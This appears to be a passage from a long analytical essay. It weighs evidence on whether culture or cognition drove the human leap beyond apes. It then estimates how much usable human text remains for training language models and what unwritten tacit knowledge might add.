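| Space | 71 per cent | 71 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Quantities | 67 per cent | 68 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Causality | 65 per cent | 66 per cent | 55 per cent |
| **All social tasks** | 74 per cent | 36 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Social learning | 86 per cent | 10 per cent | 7 per cent |
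| Communication | 72 per cent | 57 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Theory of mind | 65 per cent | 40 per cent | 36 per cent |

A comparison of children and chimpanzees provides the best experimental support for the idea that humans start out with a special talent for culture. The two groups did equally well on physical tasks, but the children were more than eight times as likely to learn from a demonstration.

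The tie between chimpanzees and children in causality depends on a single trial, in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward and 74 per cent of chimpanzees succeeded against 23 per cent of children. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged about 80 per cent and the chimpanzees about 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge the children's advantage on those tasks and suggest that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That would give humans an advantage in reasoning as well as in learning from others.

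The age gap is another difficulty. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, whereas the children still had most of their development ahead of them. The researchers chose such young children to limit the effects of schooling. But if toddlers already match mature apes at physical reasoning, older children could pull ahead because of culture, further brain growth, or both.

The tests may also be insensitive to differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they performed largely comparably to apes, which have much larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tasks can hardly distinguish a monkey from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and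 children is weak evidence of how intelligent either is, though the gap between them in social learning is much harder to dismiss.

### Does a larger group know more?

The collective brain theory predicts that people with the same brains will achieve more in larger groups. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this by putting 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video on how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in each of 15 rounds of a computer game. The net was harder to make. In larger groups, tools improved more often and got worse less often, and groups were more likely to keep making both kinds.

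Claes Andersson and Dwight Read disputed part of this in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014), arguing that larger groups had performed worse. The disagreement is about how well a larger group should be expected to do simply because it has more players. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a player on his own would have an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If players didn't affect one another, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* made a net would be 0.8 to the power *n*.

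| Group size | Groups in which nobody made a net in the last round | Share expected from numbers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53 per cent) | 64 per cent |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42 per cent) | 41 per cent |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17 per cent) | 17 per cent |
| 16 | 1 of 12 (8 per cent) | 3 per cent |

The results are close to what having more players would produce by itself. Derex replies that group size is supposed to work this way, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who retains the skill. That is fair, and the game does show that groups can preserve a skill by having more people. But it gives only weak evidence that each person becomes more capable, because individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

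Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments from four research groups in which larger groups did better. But in a paper-plane experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who saw one earlier plane improved on it over the generations, while people who saw two or four did not, possibly because the extra examples overloaded their memory. Derex and Mesoudi also note that groups in constant contact tend to settle on the same solution, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine. Some models therefore find that culture accumulates fastest when groups are only moderately connected.

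### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich developed his 2004 model to explain an apparent loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He argued that the Tasmanians had fewer people to learn from and so could no longer maintain the skills for their more difficult tools. If he is right, people with fully modern brains can lose technology because their population is too small.

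In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject nearly every part of this account. Bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they probably did so about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after the sea cut them off. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians were still making things that took more skill, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes.

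Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the model's assumptions. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best practitioner. When simulated learners copy only a parent, the link between population and skill disappears. The model also assumes that people who get worse at a skill switch to a simpler one, though they could practise more, trade with neighbours or accept a smaller catch.

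Field data are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two of the eight found an effect of population. Four of the other six linked complex technology only to environmental risk, since people in harsh places need more specialised tools. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had found an effect of population in another kind of society. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reported that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex toolkits.

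Derex and Mesoudi defend the theory by arguing that some of the negative studies reuse the same data, and that most treat neighbouring groups as isolated even though they exchange ideas. They add that risk and population explain different things, because risk determines which tools people need and population limits which tools they can sustain. Their defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people in the distant past shared ideas.

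Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that population size drives culture. But Vaesen and colleagues don't deny that culture accumulates. No single Tasmanian invented the bark canoe from scratch, regardless of how many people passed on the skill of building it.

### Stone tools and a very long start

If culture caused the human jump, archaeologists should be able to see when technology became too complex for one person to invent. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for that point by counting the steps needed to make stone tools. According to Scientific American, a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps, while a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19.

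An ASU study compared 62 ways of making tools at 57 sites with a baseline for what individuals can manage without accumulated knowledge. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that the baseline came from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which people with no experience tried to make stone tools, and rocks that experimenters struck at random. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*, making a tool took two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago, up to seven over the next 1.2 million years, and up to 18 by about 600,000 years ago, with further increases later. Tools were significantly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago.

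The date is best understood as a minimum, because wood, fibre and spoken knowledge rarely survive, and a culture could have accumulated a great deal without leaving complicated stone tools. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* reaches a similar date by a different argument, placing the first evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. People in that period began to fix stone points to wooden shafts, which required separate parts and some kind of adhesive. Modern experiments suggest this is very hard to learn just by watching. Henrich's date, well over a million years ago, is earlier than either.

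Toolmaking itself is much older. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the craft. This could mean that each generation taught the next for a very long time without improving the tools much. But Paige and Perreault's baseline suggests that individuals could have invented these simple tools independently, so repeated invention might also explain the lack of long gaps.

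On either reading, the start was slow. The step from no accumulated culture to some is central to the one-time argument, and in one version a species' power explodes soon after that step. If the step came 600,000 years ago, almost 590,000 years, or more than 29,000 generations of 20 years, passed before anyone farmed. That is quick compared with the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but most people wouldn't call it an explosion. Either accumulation takes a long time to speed up, or something else had to change as well.

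### The case for better minds

Better minds are the obvious candidate for that something else. The psychologist Steven Pinker has developed the idea of the cognitive niche. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarises it as the idea that humans adapt to more environments than other animals mainly by thinking. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, shells and speed, which take many generations to evolve. A person who can reason about cause and effect can devise a trap or a way of cooking within one lifetime, too quickly for those defences to adapt. Pinker argues that such reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation, because a good idea is worth more to people who can trade it.

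Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich answered with the cultural niche, arguing that even simple ways of living depend on local knowledge that no individual could work out, as Strain's men discovered. The two sides differ less than you might expect from their names. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that Boyd and Richerson also think individual intelligence is important in creating and selecting ideas. In their view, a population of fairly modest intelligence can, over generations, produce tools that no genius could invent alone. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork developed through a series of worse designs.

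According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, chains of laboratory participants can improve a technique without understanding why it works, as long as they copy successful solutions. This partly supports the view that culture caused the human jump. But because all the participants had human brains, such experiments show only that culture can advance while brains stay the same. They don't show that a chimpanzee's brain would have been enough.

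Fossil skulls give some support to a late change in the mind. In a 2018 paper, Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz analyzed the braincases of 20 early members of our species. By 300,000 years ago, brains were already as large as those of people today, but they were longer and flatter. They gradually became rounder and reached the modern range of shapes between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, roughly when ornaments, pigments and more varied tools became common. The modern shape develops around birth, when the brain is growing fast, so the change might reflect different wiring.

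Skull shape is weak evidence of how well people reasoned, although the match in timing is suggestive. Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the difference comes from the face rather than the brain. They found that children from about 160,000 years ago already had braincases much like those of modern children, and that early adults differed because their faces were larger. A softer diet could have changed the face without improving people's reasoning.

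The genetic evidence is also incomplete. A gene called ARHGAP11B, which other living apes lack, increases the number of cells that produce neurons in the growing brain. Neanderthals had it too, so it may help explain why they and modern humans had large brains, but not why only modern humans developed advanced technology. TKTL1 is a better candidate for a late change. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the usual modern version, which differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid, leads to more neurons. Other researchers then pointed out that some living people carry the older version.

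In 2025 Yoko Tajima and colleagues gave mice the human version of NOVA1, a gene that affects how nerve cells process the instructions from other genes. Neanderthals had a different version. The mice made different calls, which suggests that the variant affects vocal communication, but mouse calls are far simpler than human language. No known variant seems to have turned an ape into a cumulative learner by itself. Most likely many genes each contributed a little.

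### Was language a threshold?

Language could have been such a switch, because it lets people pass on what they can't demonstrate, such as where water was in a drought twenty years ago. *Did Dog Domestication Contribute to Language Evolution?* describes a tradition, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, which holds that the mental capacity for language arose quite recently and has not changed since. If so, a small biological change may have suddenly made human learning far more productive. That would be a jump in cognition, though its largest effects would have come through culture.

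In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich suggests that language grew gradually, starting with a few gestures, to which people added more symbols and eventually a little grammar. Each improvement let people pass on more culture, as letters and telephones did later. On this view, language is a product of accumulated culture that made further accumulation easier.

Genetics can at least set a minimum age for the human capacity for language. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued in 2025 that this capacity must be older than the first lasting split between human populations, because every population has language. They used 15 genetic studies to date that split to about 135,000 years ago. The capacity could be far older, and we can't tell from this argument whether it arose suddenly.

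Even the latest date this reasoning allows is more than 120,000 years before farming. So if language was a threshold, crossing it didn't quickly produce a technological civilisation. Language may have removed a limit on what people could learn from one another, but culture still took thousands of generations to accumulate.

### Why culture and cognition are hard to separate

Culture changed the bodies and brains that produced it. Cooking reduced the need for strong jaws and long guts, and Henrich argues that complicated tools gave an advantage to people who could reason about mechanisms. He also argues that the brain grew rapidly over the last two million years because larger brains became more valuable as there was more to learn. People with larger brains could then sustain still more culture. Biologists call this process gene-culture coevolution.

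*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans from two related species: Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, and Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary. Under similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better on their own. This fits the prediction that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves better individual intelligence. The evidence is modest, because the study compared only two species and they may differ in other ways, but it makes it harder to treat social learning and general intelligence as rival explanations.

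In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) think Henrich doesn't take his own theory far enough, because he treats the human talent for learning from others as a set of genetic adaptations. They ask why culture, which can produce canoes and calendars, couldn't also produce ways of learning that children pick up from the people around them. They add that copying the old, the successful or the majority is common among animals and may need only ordinary attention and associative learning. Young rats, for example, seek out a feeding adult and eat what it eats.

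If they are right, part of what looks like better cognition is also culture. A child of two and a half has already had many months of people pointing, naming things and taking turns, which could explain some of the children's lead in Herrmann's social tasks. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the apes in the study had also grown up in close contact with humans.

These feedbacks make it difficult to say that "most" of the gap comes from one cause. Suppose that what a species can do equals its brainpower multiplied by its accumulated knowledge, and that apes score 1 on each while humans score 3 for brainpower and 100 for knowledge. Humans can then do 300 times as much, and knowledge looks far more important because it contributes a factor of 100 and brainpower only a factor of 3. But if humans needed the larger brain to get beyond a knowledge score of 2, their total without it would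 have been 2 instead of 300. This second calculation is also correct, but it makes brainpower look more important.

### Is human culture special because it accumulates?

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, with no obvious limit on the kinds of things it can come to include. They conclude that other animals also build on earlier changes and copy accurately, so neither ability can explain human dominance. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex, and chimpanzee tool use, which goes back thousands of years and perhaps millions. On Morgan and Feldman's view, the one-time argument is wrong to treat the start of accumulation as the decisive event.

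Two experiments from the same year also moved the boundary. Alice Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box in which a bumblebee had to push one tab out of the way before it could push another and reach sugar. No bee learned this alone, even with many days of access. The researchers could train bees to do the first step only by temporarily rewarding it. Yet 5 of the 15 bees paired with a trained demonstrator learned the whole sequence with no reward for the first step.

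Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a machine that released peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to collect a ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. After three months, none had managed it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to do it.

The bees and chimpanzees could therefore learn something from others that they had apparently failed to invent. The strict definition of cumulative culture requires this, but it also requires a species to produce such skills itself, and here human experimenters had done that. Neither species improved or built on what it learned. This gives some support to Jan Kulveit's suspicion that other animals could already pass on more useful knowledge than they had.

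It also suggests that too few discoveries, as well as poor copying, can hold culture back. Herrmann's 10 per cent score for chimpanzees can be reconciled with van Leeuwen's result, because her subjects had one attempt at each of three problems after watching a human, while his watched members of their own group repeatedly over a long period. Chimpanzees seem able to learn from others, but slowly.

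Morgan and Feldman hypothesize about what in the human mind makes culture open-ended, which brings cognition back into the explanation. If they are right, the human jump came when a limit on cultural accumulation disappeared, not when accumulation began, and a species could accumulate culture for ages without making that jump.

### How many jumps were there?

Put in order, the finds look less like one event than like a series of accelerations.

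| Years ago | What people or their ancestors began to do | What was happening to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| About 3.3 million | Make the oldest known stone tools | Little larger than a chimpanzee's |
| About 600,000 | Make tools too complex for one person to invent | Growing |
| About 300,000 | Live as the earliest known members of our species | Modern in size, but not in shape |
| 100,000 to 35,000 | Use symbols widely and settle most of the world's continents | Reaching its modern shape |
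| About 12,000 | Farm | No known improvement |
| About 400 | Do modern science | No known improvement |

The clearest evidence for culture comes from farming and science. People in several parts of the world took up farming within a few thousand years of one another, though their populations had been apart for much longer. A new mutation is very unlikely to have appeared in all of them at once. A warmer and steadier climate after the ice age and a long accumulation of knowledge about plants are much better explanations. *Complexity and technological evolution* cites a count showing that outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields began to rise with the scientific revolution, and nobody attributes that rise to a change in the brains of seventeenth-century Europeans.

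A child from 35,000 years ago, brought up today, could very probably learn calculus. If so, almost everything that separates an engineer from an Ice Age hunter is accumulated knowledge and the institutions that maintain it. Pope's claim that culture transformed human life while the brain hardly changed is well supported, at least for this period. It does not apply to the difference between the hunter and a chimpanzee, because brains tripled in size as humans evolved.

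Whether there was one jump or several depends on the measure. The hunter's power over nature was probably closer to the chimpanzee's than to the engineer's. But the hunter's newborn could learn to do about as much as the engineer's, and far more than the chimpanzee's.

Several speed-ups could still come from a single process. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which contact between groups lets people combine their separate inventions, and some combinations allow the population to grow. A slightly larger population can then sustain disproportionately more culture. Farming would fit this pattern well, since it fed more people, who had more ideas and lived closer together. Science fits less well, because it also brought new ways of checking whether ideas were true.

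### What each answer implies for the premise

If Henrich is right, the premise is largely true, since culture came first and even the larger brain evolved in response to it. But his account gives less support to the later claim that the gain comes only once. A collective brain improves whenever it gains learners, connections or more accurate ways of passing things on, and people kept making large gains of this kind long after culture began.

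If a late change in the brain or a new capacity for language was decisive, the premise is false for the earliest and most puzzling part of the gap. A small change in how individuals think would then have let them do much more with the knowledge already around them. That would make the comparison behind the sharp left turn somewhat more convincing. The skulls and genes found so far don't establish such a change, but they don't rule it out.

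The evidence best supports the view that culture and cognition coevolved before about 100,000 years ago, so the premise that one or the other caused the jump is too simple. Human ancestors never received a large stock of culture while their minds stayed the same, and they never had modern minds without any culture. Their history is therefore a poor test of what either change would do alone.

In Morgan and Feldman's view, accumulated knowledge could account for most of the gap, but the change that mattered would be the removal of a limit on what culture could contain. Inheriting a large stock of knowledge would then not prove that a learner had made the human jump. The test would be whether it could keep adding new kinds of knowledge.

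## How much of the written record has been used

One version of the argument that pretraining is a one-time harvest holds only if models have already been trained on most of what people have written. Researchers can roughly estimate how much text has not been used, but it is far harder to measure how much more a model could learn from text it has already been trained on.

### How much public text there is

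The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the research group Epoch AI, which later updated it with figures for 2024. The paper starts with Google's search index, which it puts at about 250 billion web pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. At about four bytes per token, or word fragment, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens.

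Each of these numbers is uncertain, especially the count of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues varied all of them in a simulation and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to be worth training on. Two filtering experiments suggest that, after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without making the model much worse. In one of the experiments, adding the rest of the archive seemed to help no more than repeating the best tenth. The estimate of usable text is then multiplied by three to five, because a model can learn more by going through the same text several times.

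If developers keep 20 per cent of the 510 trillion tokens, about 100 trillion remain. If repeating that text in training is worth a factor of four, it is equivalent to about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the work, gives a final figure of 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure before repetition is more useful for estimating how much text is still unused. It is about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, or 50 to 200 trillion if developers keep between 10 and 40 per cent.

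Private text would greatly increase the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but they doubt that developers will use much of this because of privacy law, low quality and the number of companies that control it. Using all of it would delay the point at which developers run out of text by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more would hardly help either. Ten million people typing all day, every day, would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

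The estimate also leaves out printed books that aren't online, which AI companies have started to look for. Fortune (2026) reports that several Dutch antiquarian booksellers received the same bulk request and took it for a scam. According to FlowingData, the news site 404 Media hid a tracking device in an anonymous order of 1,000 books and followed it to an Amazon facility in Las Vegas. Some booksellers suspect that companies are trying to scan every book with an ISBN. Books would add more quality than volume. A hundred million different titles of 100,000 words each would come to about 12 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the usable web text.

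Old books are also attractive because no AI wrote them, which one supplier uses as a selling point in 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books Because They're Free of AI Slop*. By contrast, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the web pages in its July 2026 sample that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. That share is uncertain because Pew could date only 10 to 15 per cent of pages, and those are not a random selection. Still, there is now less new human writing than the web's growth suggests.

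### Did training sets grow as predicted?

Epoch AI's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), was too early in predicting that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality because it assumed that roughly half of such text had to come from sources like books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it further.

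The revised forecast gives 2028 as the median year in which a single training run will use the whole stock, with an 80 per cent chance of it happening between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how developers balance the size of a model against the amount of text. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training computing, but a smaller model trained on more text takes less computing to run. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, they would exhaust the stock in 2027, and at 100 times as many they would have done so in 2025.

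Training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest contained 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The following figures show sizes projected from that trend, alongside those of some of the largest training sets that developers have disclosed.

| Year | Projected training set, in trillions of tokens | Among the largest disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 to 15 | 18 (Alibaba's Qwen2.5) |
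| 2025 | 24 to 36 | 36 (Alibaba's Qwen3) |
| 2026 | 58 to 86 | 33 (DeepSeek's V4-Pro) |
| 2027 | 138 to 207 | |
| 2028 | 332 to 498 | |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a list kept by Epoch AI. The table above omits the list's figure of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, because the list doesn't explain it and gives only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model. For 2026, DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion tokens for both of its V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger one. Other developers used much less. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, though Motif's tokens are unusually long, and the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens by other developers' counts.

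The projection held in 2025, but the training sets disclosed in 2026 were about half the predicted size or less. This may not be true of the strongest models' training sets. Villalobos and colleagues had to estimate the size of those for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from the computing power used to train the models, because neither OpenAI nor Google had reported the figures. Disclosed totals can also include repeated and model-generated text, so the amount of distinct human writing may be smaller.

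The usable web is about three times as large as these training sets, so a shortage of text probably didn't cause the slowdown. Transformer attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to improve models with computing power. One of those ways is to train models to reason, which needs little human writing. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek's R1 was trained to reason on perhaps tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own. Epoch AI still thought in 2025 that developers could use up public human text before 2030.

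### Going through the same text again

A text can be in the training set without the model having learned everything in it, which is why training on the same text again can help. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating the text, or adding computer code, could make up for having up to 75 per cent less text. They also fitted a formula in which enough repetition is equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much new text, though reaching the upper end would take a very wasteful number of passes.

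Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that extra passes over the same text can harm a model, whereas in that formula they help less and less but never do harm. Computing power for pretraining was growing fourfold a year and web text by only 3 per cent, so the researchers studied what a developer with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power should do. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, more passes eventually made a model worse at predicting text it hadn't seen, because it was memorising its training text.

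Kim and colleagues reduced memorisation with weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, bigger models kept getting better, using 8 to 16 passes over the text. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Three of these models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each had learned different patterns.

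They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these techniques. In a separate test on mathematical text, models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than one trained in the usual way on all 73 billion. Most of the gain from averaging also remained when they trained one model to imitate eight, so users wouldn't have to run all eight.

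The text was the same throughout, so the usual method had left a lot in it unlearned. Kim and colleagues predict that the improvement will persist with more text, but Qwen3's training set was 180,000 times as large as their main one, so it is uncertain whether a large company could gain as much.

### How little text children need

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts the upper limit at about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words for an average person of college age. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens correspond to roughly 29 trillion words, about 80,000 times the college-age estimate. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025)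 gives a lower estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, which would come to at most 140 million by the age of 20.

The comparison is not quite fair to models, because children see and touch the things people talk about, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. A student also knows far fewer facts than a model does. But the size of the gap suggests that current training is far from the most efficient way to learn from words, which fits Sutskever's view that models learn less deeply than people.

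Frank found a difference in how the two improve. He pictures each word as a bucket that gets one more drop every time a child hears the word, and the child can say the word once the bucket is full. If the drops always stayed the same size, the odds that a child knows a given word would double when the child's age doubled. In general, the model makes these odds proportional to

age^κ,

where κ is 1 if the drops stay the same size and higher if they grow. Parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese gave values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at the lower value, the odds rise about 1,500-fold between a child's first and second birthdays. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" after one trip to the zoo.

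Frank then trained small language models from scratch on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ values were close to 1, so a new word took about as much evidence late in training as early on. The children's acceleration probably comes partly from a maturing brain, which has no equivalent in training programs, and partly from using the words they already know to work out new ones. Much larger models learn to pick up new words from context, but usually only after training on vastly more words than any child hears. Frank's small models can't show whether the larger ones speed up at that point.

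### Rewriting text to learn more from it

Developers can also get more from a text by having a model rewrite it. A fact that appears only once is easy to memorise word for word but hard to use in any other way. Training on several versions of the passage gives a model more chances to learn the fact itself.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes an experiment with articles totalling 1.3 million tokens. A model repeatedly rewrote them to produce 840 million tokens, about 650 times as many, and then trained on the result. It improved by 16.6 per cent on questions about the articles, a modest gain for so much extra text. Since the model did its own rewriting, the extra knowledge can't have come from a better model.

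Rewriting can also make poor text useful for training. *RePro* (2025) reports that, with the same total computing power, rewriting low-quality web pages and training on the results worked better than training on the best of the original pages about four times. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German model trained only on weak web text that another model had rewritten as textbooks or blog posts. It did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with, but the rewriter may have added things it had learned from its own, much larger training set. Training on model-written text can also make later models worse, so these methods keep the rewrites close to the human originals.

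How much a model gains from rewriting depends on how good it already is. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reports that a weak model's rewrites were of no real use, and that stronger models learned more than weaker ones from the same rewritten text. This gives some support to the threshold argument, which holds that a model that understands enough suddenly gets much more out of everything it has read. The benefit grew with ability in these experiments, but they did not show it appearing all at once.

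### How much is left

Developers have trained on a large part of the usable public text by volume. Qwen3's training set was about a third of the central estimate for that text, though the share ranges from 70 per cent if developers keep 10 per cent of the web to a fifth if they keep 40 per cent. Qwen3's training set was more than 3,000 times larger than GPT-2's in 2019, while using all the remaining text would allow only about another threefold increase. Most of the usable tokens may still be unused, but they are probably less valuable on average, since developers have good reason to start with the best text.

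A standard formula, which Frank also uses, shows how little that last factor of three would do. A model's error in predicting text is

error = *E* + *B*/*D*^β,

where *D* is the amount of text, *E* is the error that no amount of text could remove, and *B* and β are constants. If β is 0.3, the second part of the error shrinks as follows:

| Change | Equivalent increase in text | Reduction in removable error |
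|---|---|---|
| Reading the rest of the usable web | 3 times | 28 per cent |
| Using the methods of Kim and colleagues, if they work at full scale | 5.17 times | 39 per cent |
| Learning as much per word as a college student | 80,000 times | 97 per cent |

The last row is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether any system could learn that efficiently from trillions of words. But it suggests that more efficient learning could improve models far more than additional text would. Developers can also keep training larger models on the same text. Epoch AI expects this to bring gains equivalent to having up to about 100 times as much computing power, before levelling off.

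The threshold argument depends on how much models could still gain from learning more efficiently. The evidence is consistent with gains equivalent to having anywhere from a few times to many thousands of times as much text. The gains measured so far came from separate techniques that developers can adopt one at a time, which favours steady progress. But a company that found a way to make models learn nearly as efficiently as people do could immediately apply it to the trillions of tokens it already has. That would be a much more plausible source of a jump than the text that models haven't yet been trained on.

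## Knowledge that is not written down

The written record that models learn from contains only part of humanity's accumulated culture. The Tukanoans passed down their method of preparing manioc without books, and people in every trade still teach each other things that no text contains. If developers could collect this unwritten knowledge, it might amount to a second harvest. How much it would add depends on what models still lack and how fast people can gather it.

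Much unwritten knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not put it into words, or cannot. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

### Why some knowledge never reaches text

Some know-how is missing from text only because nobody has bothered to record it, or because someone wants to keep it private. A technician who knows that a machine jams in damp weather could write this down in a minute. Other know-how is hard to describe even when people try. An art director may see at once that a logo looks amateurish but be unable to give a beginner a rule for avoiding that look. Physical skills also depend on touch, balance and timing, so reading about how firmly to hold a wet glass does not train a hand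 to do it.

Developers would have to collect these kinds of knowledge in different ways. They can pay the technician to write a note, but they need the art director to provide many examples of good and bad work. To teach a model to handle a wet glass, they need recordings of hands doing it, or a robot that can practise.

Ordinary conversation is the largest omission from pretraining data by volume. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, points out that models learn from writing and scripted speech and have little access to unscripted conversation, which makes up most of what people say. If 8 billion people each speak 10,000 words a day, they produce about 80 trillion words daily, roughly as many as in all the usable text on the web. Most of this speech is small talk and repetition, so it contains far less new culture than its volume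 suggests. According to the essay, a start-up offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but privacy concerns will probably prevent collection on a large scale.

### Copying a laser

The best-known evidence that written instructions can be inadequate even for experts comes from a study of British physicists. In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Someone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried.

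The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins mapped twelve such links between laboratories, and in four of them someone had gone to work at the other place for a time. One visit was often not enough, and scientists who came home and built a laser that failed went back or telephoned. Most British universities depended on a government defence laboratory that was well ahead of them. A Scottish university learned instead from Americans who had taken their doctorates in the same research group. Two people told Collins about trying to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

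Secrecy explains part of this. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one scientist described telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Early journal articles showed that a team had built the laser but didn't give rivals enough information to copy it. The laboratories could have published all of this know-how.

The rest could not, because the builders themselves didn't know what mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised only from long experience that another team's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes to a precise curve, but another had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American team had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

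A film or a full parts list would have included the right transformer even though nobody knew to mention it. So records can preserve knowledge that its owners can't explain. They also preserve thousands of irrelevant details, and a learner may have to experiment to find out which details matter.

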